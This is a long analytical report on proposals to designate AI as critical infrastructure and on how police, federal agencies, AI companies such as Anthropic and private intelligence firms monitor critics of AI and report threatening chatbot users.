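On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project counts three damaged facilities and calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Montgomery counts two targets and says one strike caused no substantial disruption, while the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services.

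Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to establish what role the data centers played in supporting American military and intelligence work. The strikes therefore support two arguments for designation: a hostile government may see a commercial data center as a military target, and civilians can suffer when one fails.

But a designation would have done little to stop the drones. The list of critical infrastructure sectors is mainly used to organize protection within the United States, and CISA does not provide air defense to companies in the Gulf. The American Security Project itself says that no legal framework defines what security the US government owes to privately owned AI infrastructure abroad. Montgomery thinks China and Russia are more likely to attack the United States with hackers than with missiles. CISA's warnings and technical help would be more useful against hacking.

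#### Outages

The bank and airline outages involved a different danger. Boguslaw relies on a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that AI-driven patches caused the outages.

Better coordination might have helped the companies test patches or schedule them more safely. But banks and airlines already belong to designated sectors, and this did not prevent the outages. Designating the AI companies might help if it led them to give infrastructure operators more warning before disclosing flaws. Anthropic and others could also do this voluntarily.

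An Amazon outage in October 2025 is better evidence for ARI's argument about concentration. A configuration error in one cloud region disrupted Venmo, Snapchat, Delta Air Lines and many other services, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day, according to Montgomery. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 63 percent of the cloud market, so a failure at one can affect otherwise unconnected companies. The outage was an accident, though, and involved cloud computing in general rather than AI. It is a reason for the government to watch the largest cloud companies closely, which it could do within the current system by naming them systemically important entities.

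#### Violence in the United States

People have also attacked targets connected with AI in the United States. In April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building, and federal prosecutors charged him. Earlier that month, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers."

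These attacks give companies a legitimate reason to worry about violence, so it is unfair to assume that any interest in threats from opponents is a pretext. But both attacks were on homes, and a designation would mainly help protect companies, facilities and computer systems. The police and FBI already had the power to investigate shootings and firebombings.

The evidence for bomb attacks on data centers is much weaker. The American Security Project does not say when or where anyone launched explosives at generators, or whether the police arrested anyone. It cites no court or police records, only Boguslaw's May article in *WIRED* about official warnings of "anti-tech extremism." An advocate of the designation has thus used Boguslaw's reporting on the surveillance of critics as evidence that critics are dangerous. An explosion at a data center would probably have led to damage, a police report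 or a prosecution, which advocates could cite to make a stronger case.

The American Security Project also cites an industry survey in which 61 percent of data center professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40 percent in 2024. This shows that professionals have become more worried, but not how many attacks there were or who carried them out. Other surveys the group cites found that breaches by insiders were five times as common as breaches by outsiders. If that is right, an operator would probably gain more from checking its staff and contractors than from studying outsiders.

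### What do officials think?

The two former officials who commented on ARI's report to CyberScoop had more doubts about how a new sector would work than about AI's importance. Matt Hayden, the former assistant homeland security secretary who predicted a turf war over the lead agency, agreed that ARI's definition captures many critical industries but noted that the space and cloud computing industries had also argued for their own designations.

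Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators would all eventually receive the status. He thought CISA was well placed to lead an AI sector, but expected such a sector to bring unusual coordination problems. Both men now work for companies that sell services to government or infrastructure operators, so they may gain from more federal spending on security, though neither company's interest clearly depends on whether AI gets its own sector.

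Kolasky has since written about a somewhat different problem. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI and infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. AI needs electricity, water and communications, while companies that provide those services increasingly use AI to run them. *Load-Bearing* warns that a faulty AI control system could cut off power or water even without an attack. A status that helps protect AI companies from attackers would not necessarily make their products reliable enough for a power grid.

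The Trump administration does not appear to have said whether it supports a designation. On 29 September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the government was working to put AI models into critical sectors "as quickly as possible" to strengthen their defenses (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). He advised chief executives to keep track of which AI agents run on their systems and what those agents can access. None of this requires AI to become a critical sector itself, and Trump generally preferred voluntary measures to new rules for AI companies.

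CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has suggested that sectors should matter less. He said the agency was moving from broad categories toward the "crown jewels," the systems whose loss would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. In March, he also said that the government should not rigidly follow its list of lead agencies and that existing relationships should help decide who works with an industry, CyberScoop reported. This approach could give a few important AI data centers close federal attention without designating the whole industry. It fits poorly with ARI's request for a new sector and a single lead agency.

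CISA may also be too weak to take on another sector soon. In May, former White House cyber coordinator Michael Daniel said the agency lacked the "bench strength" to help shape the government's response to AI-enabled hacking, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, had called for the agency to have more power to work with frontier labs. McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and has cut back its help to infrastructure operators.

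The nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to police, immigration and intelligence agencies. As director, he would decide which AI companies get seats on the ANCHOR-CI councils. Those sales are not evidence of what he would do in the job, though they may worry critics of AI.

The review of National Security Memorandum 22 could also delay a decision. Congress's audit agency, GAO, has asked for better assessments of AI's risks to each critical infrastructure sector. DHS said it could not develop them until the administration finished its review, and in July it expected to complete the work by 31 March 2027. The president could designate AI sooner, but a replacement for the memorandum would be a natural place to do it.

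## Are police and federal agencies already watching critics of AI?

Yes. Police analysts have collected lawful criticism of AI data centers and sent it to other agencies as a possible sign of terrorism, even though AI is not designated as critical infrastructure. Since September 2025, the Trump administration has also adopted policies that could expose more critics of AI to investigation. But there is no public case of the government charging anyone for peacefully opposing AI.

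### The documents behind the WIRED investigation

Boguslaw's May 2026 investigation for *WIRED* provides the broadest evidence because its documents came from the FBI, DHS and fusion centers around the country. Analysts at these agencies warned that widespread use of AI could contribute to social unrest and sometimes violence, according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026).

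In one report, analysts at the New York police department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau used a new term, "anti-tech violent extremism," for a range of ideologies that they saw as a threat. The gaming news site Attack of the Fanboy, which summarized the investigation, noted that the term does not appear in any of the FBI's or DHS's public guides to domestic extremism.

Peaceful critics could end up in the category, even though the word "violent" ought to exclude them. Analysts who try to predict violence often look for opinions that violent people hold, and many peaceful people share those opinions. For example, someone who wants to burn down a data center and someone who wants a zoning rule may both be angry about electricity prices. Without a published definition, outsiders can't check how analysts tell the two apart.

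Some of the material concerns violence or calls for it. The documents cover the case of Ziz LaSota, according to Gizmodo. Police have tied LaSota's group to several killings. LaSota wrote about the dangers of AI, but none of the dead, who included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, is known to have been targeted for work on AI. The documents also include reports from SITE, a private firm that monitors extremists online. One user whose posts SITE collected apparently called for attacks on technology executives and power plants, according to The New American's *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*.

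Other documents describe lawful activity. Gizmodo reported that fusion centers took note of town halls, budget meetings and other gatherings protected by the First Amendment. Police can have ordinary reasons to know about a public meeting, such as traffic or crowd size. Most people would worry much less about a calendar entry for a heated town hall than about a list of who spoke there. It is unclear whether the fusion centers recorded names.

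Gizmodo went further than the documents do, suggesting that the threat of terrorism could give an AI-friendly administration "a convenient reason to keep tabs on" opponents of AI. That may be right, but it is a guess about motives, and local police, not the White House, wrote many of the documents. Concern about the monitoring crosses party lines. An article in *The New American*, which belongs to the far-right John Birch Society, included the views of critics who thought the monitoring was too broad.

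Fusion centers do sometimes single out a person, as a related case shows. The Colorado Information Analysis Center warned police that people were using an app called DeFlock to find and destroy license plate cameras. The warning named an Instagram account, Nomark.Project, 404 Media reported, citing documents that it and Boguslaw had obtained. Police had a legitimate interest in the subject because destroying a camera is a crime. But mapping and criticizing cameras are lawful, and a bulletin about vandalism can easily include people who do only those things.

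### The Philadelphia bulletin

Boguslaw wrote both the *WIRED* investigation and the November article, so the investigation is not fully independent support for the article. The best evidence from another reporter's work is a December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The center marked the bulletin "for official use only" and sent it through the national network of fusion centers, according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026).

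The analysts concluded that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any in the Philadelphia area. The area has about 16 data centers, and three more are proposed.

Some of what they collected could reasonably concern the police:

- An unnamed internet user wrote of wanting to "burn down" data centers.
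- People commenting on a local Facebook post discussed a proposed Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target."
- Users of an online image board talked about disabling data centers with magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse. This came from a DHS report that the analysts cited.
- White supremacists and followers of what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremism" had agitated against data centers.

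The Berwick comments are the most specific because they concern a particular site. But they appeared under a meme about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage" data centers, and The Intercept found other versions of the meme online that had nothing to do with any real building. The analysts also wrote that users had discussed methods ranging from hoax threats to chemical, biological and nuclear materials. People who post memes are very unlikely to carry out a nuclear attack on a data center, and including that possibility suggests that the analysts did little to separate plausible threats from fantasy.

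Another item was a post on the Philly Anti-Capitalist blog that called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI." In the *Dune* science fiction novels, the Butlerian Jihad is a human uprising against thinking machines. The anonymous author urged readers to "smash the screens" and attack, but named no target. A cartoon of an old computer full of arrows illustrated the post.

The most troubling passage for critics of AI lists signs that the threat might be growing. These include small acts of vandalism, but also "disruptive First Amendment activity," online calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills."

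These are poor predictors of terrorism. The Intercept cited a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center near them. Many of them will complain about their electricity bills and almost none will attack anything, so the complaints do little to identify the few who might. The analysts may have meant only that anger across the region could make an attack somewhat more likely. Even so, an officer who followed the list would spend most of their time reading peaceful people's posts.

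The police department replied after the article appeared. Its spokesperson, Sgt. Eric Gripp, said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize protected speech as criminal conduct. The department added that the center respects people's right to express opinions and advocate peacefully. The analysts did not accuse anyone of a crime for complaining about a bill, but the reply does not address the objection that they treated the complaint as a warning sign.

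The Intercept's headline goes too far in another way, by saying that police "admit" to tracking protected activity. The police wrote those words in a confidential document for other officers and made no such admission in their public reply. The next day, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported more plainly that the department had monitored social media activity critical of data centers.

Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that police scrutiny could discourage people from debating how data centers affect their communities. Even if no one is arrested, a resident might stop posting about a local project after learning that the police read such posts.

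The practice is older than the backlash against AI. Fusion centers had warned police about Black Lives Matter protesters. In 2010 Ed Rendell, then governor of Pennsylvania, apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Outside Philadelphia, the intelligence bureau of the U.S. Capitol Police, which protects Congress, has also warned of possible violence against data centers, according to Boguslaw and another journalist, Ken Klippenstein.

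Gripp said fusion centers help people understand threats to "critical infrastructure" and businesses, among other things. The Philadelphia analysts described data centers as infrastructure. They could write the bulletin and share it nationally without a presidential decision about AI.

### Memorandum 7

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 in September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. According to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, the memorandum orders a national strategy to "investigate and disrupt" networks and organizations that "foment political violence," so that police can step in before violence happens.

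Counterterrorism normally aims to stop attacks before they happen, but it is hard to decide whom to investigate when nobody has yet done anything. According to Inkstick, a national security magazine, Trump's memorandum associates domestic terrorism with beliefs including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender.

Opposition to technology is not among these beliefs, so fearing that AI will take jobs or escape human control isn't enough to make someone fit the list. Some critics could still fit it for other reasons. For example, the Philadelphia analysts took an interest in an anti-capitalist blog, and many left-wing opponents of data centers object to the power of large companies.

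It isn't clear that the memorandum caused the police monitoring. The Philadelphia center wrote its bulletin about three months later, but fusion centers had produced similar warnings about other movements under earlier presidents. The memorandum may have encouraged analysts to look harder at political opposition without prompting this bulletin.

The memorandum's legal force is also limited, because no US law lets the president designate a domestic group as a terrorist organization the way the State Department designates foreign ones. Salon (2025) argued that the memorandum works mainly by discouraging speech and activism. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told Salon that it puts protest activity, as well as crime, "in the crosshairs of federal law enforcement."

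In December 2025 the Justice Department followed it with instructions to prosecutors on domestic terrorism. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the offenses prosecutors should consider range from firearms and explosives crimes to impeding federal officers, disruption on federal property, and tax fraud by extremist groups. Prosecutors must also seek longer sentences under the federal terrorism guidelines wherever those apply.

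The list includes picketing only when it is intended to obstruct the administration of justice. That law concerns courts, judges, jurors and witnesses, so it would not cover a picket outside OpenAI's office or a data center. The tax provision may matter more to organized critics. Arnold & Porter thought it might signal an interest in the tax-exempt status of nonprofits.

Protests against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) give some idea of how prosecutions of demonstrators can go. Inkstick counted more than 100 federal cases and reported that prosecutors had lost an extraordinary number of them. By comparison, juries and judges acquitted fewer than 1 percent of federal criminal defendants in 2024. This suggests that courts remain a check on weak cases, but the defendants still had to go through an arrest and a trial.

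### The warning about foreign agents

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public warning about unregistered foreign agents. The law does not allow people to be imprisoned merely because their protest happens to please a foreign government, though some activists took the warning to mean that it does.

*DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the Justice Department's description of two laws that apply when a person acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government." The department said the laws help stop foreign governments from illegally influencing public debate through "undisclosed agents," "covert funding" and other deception. It also acknowledged First Amendment protections.

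One of the two laws is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, an agent of a foreign principal must disclose certain information unless exempt. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or a private person. The Justice Department's index to the act lists a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine for a willful violation, with lower limits for some offenses.

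The other law, Section 951, covers only agents of foreign governments and officials. These agents must notify the attorney general before they act in the United States. Wiley says cases under the law generally involve spying, other secret activity or efforts to obtain technology.

Neither law requires a person to register merely for sharing a goal with another country. If a resident of Ohio campaigns against a data center and the Chinese government is pleased, the resident does not have to register. The duty arises when a person acts for a foreign principal. That can be hard to determine under FARA, which covers work done at a foreign principal's request as well as work done under its control. An American group that organized a protest at the request of a partner organization abroad might need legal advice.

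The confusion comes from one phrase about furthering "the propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power. The independent journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, described the warning as telling anyone who furthers such goals in "any public activity," including "public demonstrations," to notify the government. Given the passage that Wiley quoted, the phrase more likely describes what an agent might do for the foreign power. Klippenstein quoted the wording as "a foreign power," while the People's Forum, a left-wing organization in New York, quoted it as "the foreign power." The second version fits the narrower meaning better because it seems to refer to the power that the agent works for.

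Still, people who saw only the alarming phrase could easily have misunderstood it, and some may have decided that a protest wasn't worth the risk.

#### Was the warning about AI?

Klippenstein believes so, mainly because of its timing. On 14 September, two days earlier, Trump had posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China." He warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. In another post he used the phrase "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" for people who think AI will destroy the world or that data centers are bad for neighborhoods. On 19 September he wrote that the government would look for "BAD" using the existing criminal and civil justice system.

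The president oversees the Justice Department, so critics of AI had good reason to connect the two. But the department did not mention AI protests, and the People's Forum thought the warning was about people who oppose the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba, according to a statement that Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement reposted as *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026). House Republicans had subpoenaed the People's Forum a few weeks earlier. Both interpretations are inferences from recent events, and both could be partly right.

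Aaron and Hickey (2026) discussed the September warning on a podcast episode, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, whose description called the warning "unusual." It came after a quiet period. In 2025 Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, limited criminal FARA cases to "conduct similar to traditional espionage" and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. Wiley thought the warning might mean more enforcement was coming.

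At least one later case fits the older and narrower approach. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges on 18 November against Igor D'iu, whom prosecutors accuse of surveilling a Silicon Valley technology and defense company for Russia. The charges include interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The alleged conduct is very different from holding a sign outside a company's office, though one indictment can't show how prosecutors will treat protesters.

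### Congress and the search for Chinese influence

Republicans in Congress had connected opposition to data centers with China months before Trump's posts. In early June, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee led by its chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked the White House and FBI Director Kash Patel for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centers. On 10 June, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation.

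Cotton's main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits. According to Klippenstein, Cotton claimed that Singham's network had spent years producing material against American AI infrastructure and that the Chinese government was its "ultimate paymaster." Fox News (2026) reported that lawmakers in both chambers were investigating nonprofits in the network and asking whether the groups should register under FARA.

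Some evidence points to Chinese activity. A June brief from FDD (2026) compared an influence operation that OpenAI had reported to one in 2022, when covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants. OpenAI needs data centers and benefits if the public distrusts their opponents, so findings from other investigators would be especially useful. But the earlier operation makes OpenAI's report more believable.

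Evidence that China tried to influence Americans doesn't show that it succeeded, or that American opponents of data centers work for it. Foreign accounts often amplify complaints that people already have, and the local complaints behind November's votes can be explained without foreign influence. Senator Cotton himself wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources (Senator Cotton's office, 2026).

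The inquiries have also reached beyond data centers. In a letter of 21 July, Representative Gooden's office (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked organizations that violate disclosure laws, and to examine whether groups properly disclose money from adversarial governments in connection with "AI-related advocacy efforts." The request could cover groups that campaign for AI safety rules or a pause in development.

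Even public discussion with Chinese researchers has attracted suspicion. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. Two of the four speakers were Chinese, and one taught at Tsinghua University. The Washington Times (2026) described the panel in its article on Cotton's letter, in which he called Tsinghua a key part of China's effort to combine civilian and military research. Talking to a Tsinghua professor in public does not make an American a foreign agent, though the university's military research may be a real security concern.

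A proper investigation into secret Chinese funding would still create a risk for other critics, because investigators often have to look at an organization's donors and messages before they can tell whether a foreign government is involved. People with no foreign ties could end up in the investigators' files, even if the investigators never find any foreign involvement.

### What has happened to individual critics?

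No public record shows prosecutors charging anyone for lawful opposition to AI. The suspect in the April firebombing of Sam Altman's home faces federal charges for alleged violence. Cotton complained in June that no entity in the Singham network had faced charges under FARA, and no such case appears to have become public since.

The FBI does not appear to have publicly acknowledged questioning anyone over peaceful criticism of AI. But people visited by agents may not want to talk about it, so there could be unreported cases.

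The House subpoenas to the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and the Tricontinental Institute are the closest thing to direct federal pressure on a group of critics. The People's Forum said the subpoenas were for internal communications and financial records. It described the inquiry as an attack on antiwar activism and did not mention AI in its statement. The subpoenas show how Congress can pressure organizations it suspects of foreign ties, but they are weak evidence of a campaign against critics of AI.

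Police have recorded what some critics wrote. The Philadelphia analysts put the name of a blog, a post from a local Facebook account and several people's comments into a bulletin for agencies across the country. Federal rules limit how long police may keep some kinds of intelligence about people, but these critics would probably never have known about the bulletin if someone had not given it to a reporter.

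The FBI and DHS do not appear to have publicly explained in detail the documents in the *WIRED* investigation or what the agencies count as anti-tech extremism. The public also cannot tell whether any peaceful critic is on a federal terrorism watchlist, because the government generally refuses to confirm or deny who is on one.

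## How do AI companies and private intelligence firms monitor critics?

AI companies watch for protests near their offices and executives, keep track of people they consider dangerous, and sometimes report their own users to the police. Private intelligence firms offer companies, and in at least one case a federal agency, reports on opposition to AI. Most of the public evidence is about Anthropic, because its security staff have described their work in interviews and reporters have found several cases in which the company contacted the authorities. All of this has happened without a critical infrastructure designation.

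### Anthropic's security program

In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an enterprise intelligence specialist at a salary of $180,000 to $230,000. Boguslaw reported in the *Prospect* on 9 September that the specialist would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, nation-state targeting of the AI sector." The work includes collecting open-source intelligence (information from public sources such as social media) on "specific threats, actors, and events."

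Boguslaw's argument depends most on the word "activism," which Anthropic's posting lists as a threat alongside terrorism and crime. The quoted passage doesn't limit the word to activists who break the law. A company has ordinary reasons to want to know about a lawful protest, which might block an entrance or a street. But someone hired to investigate "actors" as well as events might also research its organizers. The posting doesn't show whether Anthropic keeps files on such people.

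In 2025, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, appeared on a podcast with a colleague, Zach Melvin, and the chief executive of Samdesk, a company that sells Anthropic early warnings of disruptive events. Ellison described an executive's trip to a major city where a protest was planned. The organizers moved the protest forward because of a problem with permits, and Samdesk alerted Anthropic about 60 minutes ahead. Anthropic's security staff then chose another route and took the executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

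This is a mild form of monitoring. In Ellison's account, Anthropic needed to know when and where the protest would happen, but not who would be there. The protest may have had nothing to do with AI, since its subject doesn't appear in the quoted parts of the interview. Samdesk's chief executive was also in the conversation, and a story about an alert helping a customer avoid trouble is good advertising for the company.

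Anthropic also monitors individuals. "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," the company told *The Wall Street Journal* in July, in a statement Boguslaw quotes. Anthropic said the process helped it notice early when someone's behavior was escalating. According to the *Journal*, Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

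Corporate security teams often keep such lists because repeated strange letters followed by a visit to the office are more worrying than a single letter. Critics most need to know what gets someone onto the list, but Anthropic does not appear to have published its criteria, the number of people it tracks or how long it keeps their records. Anthropic could easily defend a list of people who have made threats, but including people who regularly attend protests would support much of what Boguslaw fears.

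#### Is it "pre-crime"?

Boguslaw writes that Anthropic is taking a "pre-crime" approach. The term comes from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The term does not appear in the passages Boguslaw quotes from the job posting or the interview. The closest match is a remark by an Anthropic security manager on the podcast, who wanted to move from reacting to incidents toward "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management."

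That remark supports the claim that Anthropic wants to predict trouble, but nearly all security work involves some prediction, such as deciding to send an executive through a service entrance. "Pre-crime" suggests punishing people for what they might do, and a company can't arrest anyone. The term fits better when a company reports someone to the police before any attack, though a threat can itself be a crime.

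Common Dreams made the claim stronger in its summary of the article by tying the "pre-crime" approach to the advertised job. Boguslaw had used the phrase for the company's security work in general.

### The Claude user in San Francisco

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Markus Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's summary of reporting by *The San Francisco Standard*. The man told the *Standard* that he was "just fucking around." As of 4 September, he had not been arrested or charged.

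According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told the police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy. That description is much broader than the remark about Amodei. The man may have written something that justified it, but the police could not check, and had to judge how dangerous he was from a summary by the company he had allegedly threatened.

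The refusal has a reasonable basis. Anthropic says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant. This protects users from having their conversations handed to any police officer who asks. But Anthropic makes an exception for emergencies in which someone faces imminent physical harm or death. That exception would seem to apply if the company thought its staff were about to be shot, and if it didn't think so, it is less clear why it told the police that the man was going to kill everyone.

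The delay of more than three days between the messages and the call raises a similar question. Anthropic's reviewers may not have seen the messages until after the weekend. A spokesperson told the *Standard* that the case was "our safeguards process working as intended," which does not explain the timing or the refusal.

Anthropic has been more forthcoming in other cases. In late September, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes what followed, based on the arrest report. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a team of human reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and she faces a felony charge under a Florida law on threats of mass shootings or terrorism.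 According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary."

In a third case, Anthropic gave the FBI a South Korean man's messages and data after he threatened its headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, published on 3 December. Anthropic does not appear to have explained why it handed over messages in this case but not in the San Francisco one.

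All three people allegedly threatened violence, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic reported any of them for criticizing AI or joining a protest. The cases show how easily information can pass from an AI company to the police, but they are poor evidence that AI companies report peaceful critics. They may not be typical, since reporters may be more likely to learn about cases that lead to an arrest or a police visit.

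### What are the companies' rules?

Anthropic's privacy policy gives it more freedom to share user data than its policy on government requests does. Constantin reported that the version in force since 10 September lets Anthropic share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property." The harm need not be imminent and can be to property alone. This wording might cover a user who told Claude about a plan to cut a data center's power cables, even if nobody would get hurt, but on an ordinary reading it would not cover a user who asked for help writing a protest leaflet.

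Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for not telling users who decides to call the police, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to conversations that reviewers read and choose not to report. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in San Francisco or Florida.

OpenAI has published a somewhat clearer rule for ChatGPT. When its systems detect a user who is planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. The team may also contact the police if it finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others," according to a company statement quoted by *Futurism*. This wording covers threats to people but not to property alone. *Futurism* asked how OpenAI would deal with swatters, who trick the police into sending armed officers to a victim's home. A swatter could pretend to be someone else and type violent threats into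 ChatGPT so that OpenAI contacts the police.

OpenAI used this power in August, when it told the FBI about a Florida man who had described a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, and the police arrested him, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

Google and Meta have general policies that let them give the police information in emergencies. Neither appears to have published a comparable rule on when its staff will report a chatbot user on their own initiative. Less is also known about how these companies and OpenAI monitor protests.

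#### What the transparency reports leave out

Several AI companies publish how many government requests for user data they receive. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and 10 emergency requests. Anthropic reported no requests of any listed type for the first half of 2025. These figures exclude secret national security requests, which companies must report separately.

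Anthropic's figures count only government requests, so they may understate how often the police see what people write to Claude. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists zero emergency requests and does not count the company's own referrals, according to a *Tom's Hardware* article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). If Anthropic keeps counting this way, the San Francisco, Florida and South Korean cases could all be missing from its 2026 figures.

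This makes it hard to test claims about over-reporting. A company could report ten users a year or ten thousand, and its published figures would look the same. The public would learn much more if companies published the number of referrals and how many led to an arrest or charge, which they could do without identifying anyone.

Companies can also share information about users in their reports on misuse. A September report by Anthropic (2026) describes hacking operations that its staff disrupted. The people behind them included criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups and "politically motivated individuals". They had allegedly used Claude for hacking, so the report is not evidence that Anthropic investigates users for their politics.

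### Does this conflict with Anthropic's stand against mass surveillance?

Boguslaw argues that the monitoring of activists is "at odds" with Anthropic's attempt to present itself as more responsible than OpenAI. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes," according to Scientific American.

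The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Mass surveillance usually means that a government collects information on a large part of the population, most of whom it has no reason to suspect. A security team that looks for protests on an executive's route does something much narrower. Boguslaw also doesn't show that Anthropic uses Claude to monitor activists.

Amodei's reasons for opposing mass surveillance also apply to some private monitoring. He has warned that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life," as quoted by The Spokesman-Review. He was discussing government use of data, such as the browsing and location records that federal agencies buy from brokers. An analyst who collects an activist's public posts, event listings and photographs could build a similar picture, though on a far smaller scale.

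Anthropic's screening of Claude conversations comes closer to mass surveillance in its reach. According to the Florida arrest report, the platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content. Such a system has to process the messages of many people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic can reply that it is looking for dangerous uses of its own product and that people read only a small share of the conversations, and both would be important differences from a government program. Still, critics of AI who use Claude have to trust Anthropic to apply its rules fairly to people who dislike the company.

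Anthropic has also been hiring for "national security sales," which Boguslaw treats as a sign that tension with the Pentagon has eased. Selling software to the military gives Anthropic another reason to want good relations with security agencies, though it doesn't require a company to give up its limits on surveillance. Anthropic did not comment for the article.

### What do private intelligence firms sell?

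Private intelligence firms research risks for companies and governments. On 10 August, Boguslaw described three firms that treat opposition to AI as one of these risks. The *Prospect*'s evidence shows what each firm offered but very little about who bought it.

RANE Network made the clearest offer to a government body. In March 2025, it emailed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate sale and transmission of electricity, gas and oil. It offered a report on "rising anti-technology sector sentiment among both the public and governments around the world." The report would cover the causes of this hostility, the role of misinformation and conspiracy theories, and risks to supply chains.

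Governments sometimes buy such reports, as Pennsylvania's homeland security office did, but Boguslaw does not show that the commission bought this one, asked for it or even replied to RANE's sales email. One of the proposed topics was what technology companies could do to reduce their risks. That is an odd topic for an energy regulator, so RANE may have sent much the same pitch to many organizations.

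In May 2026, RANE also held an hour-long webinar on the backlash against technology. Its analysts discussed protests by artists, environmentalists, labor unions, laid-off workers, and people worried about civil liberties or mental health. One analyst then warned that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of going beyond protest to "violent extremism." That may be true of a few groups, but discussing them all in the same presentation might lead clients to see a union picket and a bombing as different stages of the same problem.

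In 2011, hackers stole millions of emails from the intelligence firm Stratfor, some of which described its monitoring of critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola. RANE didn't buy Stratfor until 2020, so the emails are better evidence of what the industry has sold than of what RANE sells now.

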